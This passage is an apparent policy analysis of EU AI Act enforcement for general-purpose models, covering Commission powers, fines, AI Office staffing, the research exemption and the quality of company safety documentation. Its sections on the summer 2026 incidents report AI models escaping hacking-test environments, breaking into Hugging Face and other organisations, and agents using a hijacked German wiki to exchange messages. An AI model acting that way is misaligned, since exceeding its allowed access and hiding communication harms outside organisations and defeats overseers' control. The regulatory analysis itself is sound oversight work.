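A result like that could support an order to add safeguards, since it comes from the Office's own evaluation and could raise serious and substantiated concern. Before requesting any measure, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Christoph compares this to competition cases in which companies promise to change their behaviour and the Commission makes no formal finding against them.

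According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can order a provider to comply with Article 53 on documentation and Article 54 on representatives, but the provision does not mention Article 55, which governs the quality of the tests. The Commission could therefore order a company to complete its Annex XI file, including the description of its tests, but could not use the same provision to order better tests. If the tests were poor, it would have to evaluate the model and establish a serious concern, or fine the company for the breach.

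By contrast, restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be "necessary and appropriate", as every measure under Article 93 must be. As written, the Article therefore makes recall, the most severe measure, easier to justify than an order to add a filter. In practice, a court would probably require very strong reasons to accept that a recall was appropriate. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, who confirmed on 11 September that the Commission could recall models, but only "in extreme cases and where necessary".

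The July rules also let the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, which requires evidence pointing to a breach but not yet proof of one. The speed matters because a Model Report can arrive on the day of release, when officials have no time for a full evaluation.

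A company could challenge such an order by arguing that the Act's own provisions on general-purpose models do not mention interim measures. They authorise the Commission to set "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, which a court might not read as permission to create a new power. The Commission could reasonably reply that it already has the power to restrict a model and is only using it more quickly. The issue will probably reach the Court of Justice if the Commission ever keeps a major model off the market in this way.

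Article 94 gives providers procedural rights that, according to Recital 164 (reproduced by Springlex), come from Article 18 of the EU's general regulation on product surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for a measure, tell the company how to appeal and normally allow it at least ten working days to comment beforehand. In urgent cases, the authority can act first but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

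### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access to a model or failing to comply with a measure. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine in each case is 3% of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for unanswered requests and refused access, but Article 101 does not include one.

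| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Highest possible fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

The fixed amount applies to companies with turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in theory face a fine larger than its annual sales. For most other breaches of the Act, small companies face whichever ceiling is lower, but Article 101 has no such exception. The fine must still be proportionate, so the Commission could hardly justify the maximum for a start-up's minor mistake.

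Article 101 does not specify whether "turnover" means the provider's own or that of its whole corporate group. Using the group's turnover could greatly raise the maximum fine for a developer that belongs to a larger company. Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the provider made in a code of practice. Before imposing the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings. The July rules give the provider at least 21 days to reply and limit the reply to 50 pages, with any supporting evidence in annexes. The provider also gets access to the Commission's file. The provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

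The Commission normally has five years from a breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the breach if it is continuing. A new request for information or for access to the model restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. Time while a case is before the Court does not count. If a company gave a misleading answer on 14 September 2026, for example, a further request on 1 March 2030 would extend the deadline from September 2031 to March 2035. Later requests could extend it to September 2036 at most. The Commission can also reopen a case it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

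Forkast counted no fines in the first 32 days after the powers took effect, but the Office sent its first requests only on the 22nd day, so this is weak evidence of leniency. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a better guide to the likely pace. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law taking effect for large platforms in August 2023, and that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025.

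### Staff and expertise

The Office has broad powers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code had called for 100 staff in the AI safety unit. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks and dozens of experts have since asked the Commission for 160 by 2030.

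As a rough calculation, suppose a thorough evaluation takes four people 20 business days for each of the four specified risks, or 320 person-days in total. If each of the 36 staff works 220 days a year, they have 7,920 person-days between them, enough for about 25 such evaluations if they did nothing else. But officials also have to read Model Reports and incident reports, conduct the dialogues, and follow up more than 30 requests. They could probably manage a handful of full evaluations a year, while the leading companies release new models every few months.

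The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Abate works on the safety, verification and control of AI systems, and his work there will include supporting the Office's model testing.

The Scientific Panel adds 60 experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as its chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes November discussions about the scope of the panel's first work on evaluation methods and on each of the four specified risks. The members' expertise is useful, but they serve in a personal capacity and cannot replace full-time staff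 who know a company's documents well.

Hiring outside evaluators would help, but Christoph warns that few are qualified to assess the most advanced models. The providers of these models need the same people for their own external tests. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against many of the most experienced testers, though they don't automatically exclude anyone.

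*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resources of enforcement. AI Founders expects the Office to respond mainly to complaints and other tips, because it has too few people to check every company systematically. The copyright requests in August fit this prediction, since they went to companies that had failed to publish a summary or answer a question, and such omissions are easy to spot. A Model Report that covers every required item but relies on weak tests is much harder to catch, because an official with the right expertise has to find the time to read it closely.

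## Do the duties cover models that are still inside the lab?

Developers often use their models long before releasing them, but most of the deadlines count from the release date. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Whether the Act covers unreleased models became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers.

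### The research exemption

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission has said publicly that the Act does not apply to these activities.

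Article 2(6) adds an exemption for models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Recital 25 narrows this exemption by distinguishing scientific research from "product-oriented" research. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, where scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and normally uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study it would be scientific, while improving the training methods for the next product would not. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, since some purely scientific projects, such as CERN's particle collider, are enormous. Testing the hacking skills of a model that a company may later sell looks product-oriented, so the company would have to rely on Article 2(8) instead.

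That provision has its own exception for "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. A model's unplanned escape from a test hardly fits that definition.

### Duties that begin during development

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as its release and use. The duty to notify the Commission of such a model can also arise before training ends. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers from March 2025, acknowledges the exemption but adds that several duties "explicitly or implicitly pertain to the development phase". That statement covers only models intended for the market, so it leaves open whether the duties apply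 to a model that a company never intends to release.

The Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, requires risk assessment throughout the model lifecycle. However, it sets out how to comply with the Act's duties, so it cannot extend them to models the Act exempts.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 considerably narrow the exemption. They state that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" (quoted in PPC Land). Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the rule treating all versions from one such run as the same model also applies to development before release. An unreleased version of a released model is therefore legally on the market already, which weakens a company's claim that testing it is exempt.

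The guidelines also treat some internal use as placing on the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, this covers using a model in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that reviews security flaws in a company's public chatbot might qualify, even if no customer uses that model directly.

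Recital 97 supports a broader argument for covering the most capable models. A model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal use, but the European Commission's reading is that it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Pistillo points out that companies usually give a model tools and build it into a system before using it internally, so few powerful models would escape this rule. Excluding them would also be odd, because the Act could then apply to a weak internal system but not to one built on the company's most capable model.

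This argument has two weaknesses. A recital cannot override the articles. Also, putting a system into service means supplying it for use in the EU, so a system that only staff in San Francisco use would probably not qualify. Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if European staff used the system's output.

### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had caused a security incident that Hugging Face had reported the week before, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The models had left the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model.

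OpenAI had missed several warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes the company's technical report of 26 August, according to which an internal team saw in late May that models were reaching the open internet. After another alert on 27 June, staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that it had never placed on the market.

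The announcement prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed that three versions of Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, Euronews (2026) reported. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed the access until that week, and Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

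GovTech reports that the models included Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Article 2(8) exempts only testing before release, so Anthropic could not rely on it for any test it ran after putting the tested model on the EU market.

Much less is public about what the companies told the AI Office. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with both companies. Both later supplied documents voluntarily. Neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published the date of first contact or said whether either company filed a formal incident report on these breaches. If the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches applied, OpenAI's report was due by 26 July at the latest, and Anthropic's by about 1 August.

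OpenAI did file an incident report on a separate case, in which its agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received the report but would not say when it arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that incident reports must be "quite precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take. OpenAI may have thought it had a legal duty to report, or it may just have been cautious. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has explained which duty the report was supposed to meet.

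### From voluntary documents to formal requests

The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the summer breaches insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report of 14 October.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October, but they may have been part of the Office's first round on 24 August, and October may be when the names became public. On 12 October, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) covered an interview in which Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The topics that the commissioner listed in Dublin two days later match those of the August requests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’*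 (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions covered whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information. As Uuk reports, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
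- what they knew about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The last two questions are useful to the Commission even if the exemption covers the incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both have models on the EU market, and the Commission may ask how they manage the risks of those models.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. According to Stanciuc, a spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced proceedings or found that either company broke the Act.

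### The dispute over the Act's reach

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service because the agent escaped (Bot Mutiny quotes both remarks).

Küsters, of the think tank CEP, reaches a similar conclusion about incident reports in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, because OpenAI was testing the model internally and had not released it. Küsters considers this a serious gap. The most demanding tests take place before release, so the exemption applies just when a company is finding out how dangerous its model is. In aviation, by contrast, independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

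The Commission takes a broader view of its powers. An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and "has an impact on the EU market". Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

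The comparison is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it has little support in the text of the Act. OpenAI did not supply its model to Hugging Face in the course of business, and the definition of placing on the market does not mention harm inside the EU. A court might still interpret the exemption in light of the Act's purpose. Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world.

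The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model shares a pre-training run with a model OpenAI had already released, because it would then not matter that OpenAI never released the research version. The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol could also help the Commission if that model was on the EU market at the time of the test. The AI Office can ask OpenAI about both facts. The main risk for the Commission is that the Court of Justice, which is not bound by the guidelines, might hesitate to bring years of laboratory work under the Act because of a single release.

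The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, an option that people familiar with the matter mentioned to Bloomberg. This fits Article 55(1)(b), which refers to development. The argument is strongest for a model that the company later released, because the company then clearly had a duty to assess the risks of developing it. For a model that stayed in the lab, the Commission would again need to show a link to a model on the market.

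The companies could also argue that the Commission cannot punish these breaches because they happened before 2 August 2026, when it gained its power to fine. The duties had already applied for a year by then, but the Commission would have a stronger case if it relied on failures that continued after that date, such as a risk assessment that a company had still not corrected.

The Commission told MLex in September that internal use of a model, including the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". According to MLex, he thinks the EU would have to update the Act if the exemption did cover models that escape. The uncertainty is also a practical problem for companies,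 which have to decide which internal models to document before anything goes wrong.

### What a ruling would mean for documentation

If either company challenged a fine, the Court of Justice's reasoning would matter at least as much as the result, because the documents required for an internal model would depend on why the Act covered it.

| Document | If the exemption applies | If the model counts as a version of one already on the market | If internal use counts as placing on the market |
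|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Required only if the company later releases the model | The company updates the existing file | Required from the start of that use |
| Model Report, for Signatories | Due only on release | The company updates the existing report if the new version undermines its case for accepting the risks | Due when that use starts |
| Report on a serious incident | Voluntary | Required | Required if the incident happens after that use starts |

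Even after a ruling for the companies, the documents would have to cover some laboratory work. Providers have to describe in the technical documentation how they tested a model, so an escape during testing should appear there if they later release that model. Signatories may also have to revise the Model Report on a released model after a serious incident with a similar one. For example, OpenAI might have to explain why its case for releasing GPT-5.6 Sol still holds after what the research model did.

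But under the Act, a company would not have to document a research model that it never releases, however capable the model is. Companies would also have a reason to keep their strongest models internal for longer. The AI Office would learn about those models mainly from what companies chose to tell it or from people the models had harmed.

If internal use counted as placing on the market, the Office would get its information much earlier. A company that used a model internally for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would have to submit the Model Report and finish its full risk assessment, including any outside testing the Code requires, by the start of those six months. Some companies might respond by keeping new models away from their European staff and operations.

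Even this reading might not cover the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo proposes that the Act should apply once a company deploys a model internally, and that earlier research and testing should remain exempt. On that view, OpenAI would have to document a research model that its engineers already relied on, but perhaps not one that it was still only testing. Pistillo leaves open exactly which activities before deployment are exempt.

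Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in testing before release, through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. An addition to the Code could work even if the Court upheld the exemption, because Signatories can promise more than the Act requires. But it would not bind companies that have refused to sign, such as Meta, and the Commission could not fine a Signatory merely for breaking a promise that went beyond the Act.

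## Are the documents informative, and can anyone check them?

Almost nobody outside the AI Office can read a Model Report. Researchers judging companies' documentation have to rely on what companies publish: Frameworks, system cards, the shorter model cards, and summaries of training content. These are imperfect substitutes, because a company may tell officials much more than it tells the public. But they show which subjects companies will discuss publicly when they have little obligation to.

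No study appears to have scored these documents item by item against the final Code. The closest is a table by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which sets companies' Frameworks beside Measures 4.2, 8.1 and 8.2, which cover release decisions and responsibility for risk. The table includes eight developers but lists no Framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### What Frameworks commit companies to

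*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compared the Code's third draft with Frameworks, model cards and other public documents from over a dozen companies. For most of the draft's safety and security measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. Much of the draft therefore had a precedent in documents that companies had already published.

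Five of more than a dozen companies is still a minority, so most may have published nothing on a typical measure. A statement can also be relevant without committing the company to anything. For example, a company that writes that it "may" consult outside testers has said something relevant to outside testing without promising any. The study expressly avoids judging legal compliance, and the final Code differs from the draft.

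A stricter study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the commitments in twelve companies' Frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have received 54%, so an impossibly high standard does not fully explain the low scores.

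The 18% figure does not measure compliance with the Code, because it is based on different criteria. But some of the weakest areas overlap with the Code's requirements. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and Measure 4.1 requires Signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and Signatories must do some open-ended testing.

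Governance scores were also low. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Under Measure 8.1, the Signatories among them now have to create these roles or show the AI Office that an alternative works as well. They may have done so already, because the study scored only written commitments and gave no credit for a risk team that a company had not described.

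### Training is the worst-covered subject

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, is the broadest survey of what companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies wrote reports for the project, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time.

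The 13 companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The table shows the share of indicators satisfied on selected subjects, for all 13 companies and for five prominent Signatories of the Safety and Security chapter.

| Subject | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
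| Size and make-up of the data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Computation, energy and hardware | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Capabilities and their evaluation | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Risks and their evaluation | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety mitigations in the model | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

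Companies have reasons to be open about some of these subjects and not others. A use policy helps protect a developer when customers misuse its model, whereas disclosing details of training data can help copyright holders sue the developer. Wan and colleagues also suggest that companies see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage.

The EU's documentation could also give officials more non-public information about data and computation than about any other subject. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computation and energy their final training run used, and the Model Documentation Form requires both figures. The developers whose models are thought to have used the most computation disclosed the least about it.

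Companies disclosed somewhat more about training methods. About half described the stages of training and the purpose of each, a smaller share than in earlier editions. Seven listed the abilities they had trained for after pre-training. Outsiders could not establish even the order of the training phases for the remaining companies, though the Form's brief sample answer includes this information.

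Outsiders can reproduce few of the companies' evaluations. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two published the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM made its results reproducible. Eight companies listed the safety mitigations they had applied after pre-training, three published evidence of how well these worked, and none made that evidence reproducible.

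The Index works best as a baseline for the AI Act, because it scored companies' flagship models as of May 2025, before the duties applied. Signatories of the Code scored slightly higher than other companies, but signing can explain little of the difference, because companies prepared their reports before the Code was final. The average score fell from 58 the year before, but the size of the fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025.

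### The public summaries of training content

The summary of training content is the only document whose quality outsiders can assess directly, because every provider must publish one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the official template into 242 checks of whether an answer was clear, complete and usable. In January 2026 they searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements. The missing summaries did not prove a breach, because older models have a transition period, but some developers still had no summary when the AI Office sent its copyright questions in August.

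The search found four summaries from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored highest, at 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about whether public data had been used in training by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, so the low scores may partly reflect a different purpose.

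A company can get a high grade without revealing much. Bria AI scored 87% and 95%, but it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires relatively little information about such data. The graders also worked from the published documents. They could spot an empty or contradictory field, but a false answer that was clear and complete could still have scored well.

The people who produce training data get even less attention. *ES-Trace* (2026) scored 26 model cards for code-writing and general-purpose models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. The cards scored highest on general transparency and acknowledging sources, and largely neglected six aspects, mostly social and labour-related. Labour conditions matter for alignment as well as fairness, because a rater with ten seconds per answer will probably reward a confident tone over accuracy. The Form has no field for how a company instructs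 or pays its raters.

### Checking the company's word

A complete document can still be wrong, because companies write their own documentation. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised this problem in an open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computation and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to follow up its requests for information with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

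Training computation is probably the easiest claim to check. The invented model in the earlier example took 1.8×10^25 operations and 12.5 million hours on H100 chips. Suppose its provider reported 9×10^24 operations, just below the threshold for systemic risk. If officials requested the cloud invoices and found 12.5 million chip-hours, the reported figure would imply that the chips had run at about 20% of their peak speed, half the true rate. The provider might reply that much of the time was spent on failed runs. Officials could then ask for the training logs, which normally record how many tokens the model processed, so a dishonest provider would have to falsify both the logs and the invoices consistently.

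Test results are harder to check because they vary by chance. Suppose a company reports that its model solved 62% of 200 hacking challenges, and officials test the same version on 200 new challenges of equal difficulty. Two honest results could easily differ by nearly 10 percentage points, so a score of 70% would prove little, but 80% would need explaining. The company's figure might be wrong, or the officials may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. To tell which, they would also have to repeat the company's original test with its code and prompts.

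New test questions help with another gap that Wan and colleagues found. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Training on the answers to a virology exam inflates a model's score and so exaggerates the danger, while training on the prompts from a refusal test makes the model look safer than it is.

Officials' access to the model also affects how far they can trust a repeated test. In discussing the draft of the Commission's procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that access affects both how rigorous an evaluation is and how much confidence others can place in it. Under the final rules, the Commission is probably limited more by its small staff than by its legal right of access.

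Some checks need very little staff time. The AI Office could request a numbered list of every test run, with a digital fingerprint of each transcript, and choose the sample itself instead of relying on the company to draw one at random. If the company then swapped an embarrassing transcript for a better one, the new transcript's fingerprint would not match the list. The company could still leave runs off the list, although the logs of the computers that ran the tests might reveal that.

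Logs are also useful because companies make honest mistakes. Anthropic found out about its models' break-ins only when it reviewed old test runs in July 2026. If it had described those tests in June, it would have unknowingly left out the break-ins, and a request for more detail would not have revealed them.

AI agents could do some of this reading. Wan and colleagues built one to search for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. For an average of 13 indicators per company, it found relevant material that the researchers had missed, but for an average of eight, it missed material they had found. It did worst on training data and computation, which required close reading of a few long documents, and people still had to remove irrelevant results. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude while Anthropic was one of the companies being assessed, which a regulator would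 want to avoid.

Outside evaluators' reports and tips from employees can provide information missing from logs. A tip alone rarely proves a breach, but officials can use it to work out exactly what to request.

None of these methods can verify a forecast, such as the invented company's assumption about how many groups would attempt a major cyberattack. The AI Office can only ask for the reasoning behind the forecast and compare the forecast with other companies' assumptions.

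### Too loose

Critics disagree about whether the duties demand too little or too much. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve Frameworks and found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for major actions such as pausing development. They argue that this limits what a regulator can verify. The Code uses similar language for access, mitigations and much else. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art.

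Interface, a think tank, explains that rules for a fast-changing technology need some flexibility because overly specific ones are obsolete before anyone applies them, but that vague ones leave companies unsure how to comply. The Future Society proposes treating the state of the art as a process that the wider expert community advances.

That is a good answer for test methods, which improve through research. It is less convincing for an "adequate number" of evaluators or an "appropriate" safety margin, because research alone cannot determine how cautious a company should be, and somebody has to choose a number. The Code sets numbers elsewhere, such as five samples per evaluation and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and those duties are among the easiest to enforce.

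### Too costly and too revealing

Other critics want lighter rules. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European business and science leaders, lists "Simplification over Suffocation" as its first priority, although this is a general demand not aimed specifically at documentation. When Google signed the Code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

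The Transparency Index offers some evidence on how burdensome disclosure is. Companies had four weeks, or up to six on request, to report on all 100 indicators. One that declined said its team was too busy. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although another company that declined said this kind of transparency did not suit such companies. The three are imperfect comparisons for the leading laboratories. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, and a developer that spends far more on a model has more to lose if a rival learns how the model was built.

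A Model Report costs much more than a questionnaire, mainly because the company has to do the testing it describes. Reducing the paperwork would save relatively little unless the company also cut the tests, which would defeat the report's purpose. The burden could still be disproportionate for small companies, which is a good reason for the Code to let them report in less detail.

Confidentiality addresses most of the trade-secret objection because the precise figures go only to the AI Office, though they could still leak or be disclosed indirectly through another company's case file. The objection is stronger against full publication, but companies sometimes overstate it. Anthropic and Google have both cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both publish enough about their protections against model theft to meet the Index's criteria on that subject.

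### Beyond the Act

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and contained measures far outside the Act's scope.

Meta is right that many of the code's specifics are new. Article 55 does not mention six-monthly updates, random samples or a separate risk executive. But the Act provides for codes to make its general duties concrete, and Meta can still comply in another way. Meta had already published its own Framework, so it evidently did not consider such documents impractical.

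Some of the people who negotiated the Act worried more about a weak Code. In March 2025 Benifei and Artigas (2025), who had negotiated for the Parliament and the Council respectively, and other negotiators wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen. They called for a "clear, concrete and strong" Code and urged her to reject any version that did not reflect the Act's core principles. Such letters make it harder to argue that a demanding Code contradicts the legislators' intentions, though they do not determine what the Act means in court.

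### Describing a risk does not remove it

A developer could document a model fully and the model could still be dangerous. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that disclosing what a training dataset contains will not create accountability while the practices, standards and rationales behind it stay hidden. Annex XI partly addresses this by requiring developers to document their rationale for key design choices, but only officials get to read it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current Frameworks work better as tools for companies' own risk management than as a means for outsiders to hold companies to account.

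Defenders of documentation can reply that the Act also requires companies to reduce the risks they describe. Publishing a limit on acceptable risk makes it easier to notice when a company later relaxes it, and public comparisons can embarrass companies into improving. There is some evidence that such comparisons increase disclosure. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected their models' weights. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index did publish something, partly because the Index prompted new disclosures.

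That is an improvement in what companies publish, but neither study measured whether any model became safer. Records also help only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's staff let their evaluation continue despite the alerts that preceded the Hugging Face breach.
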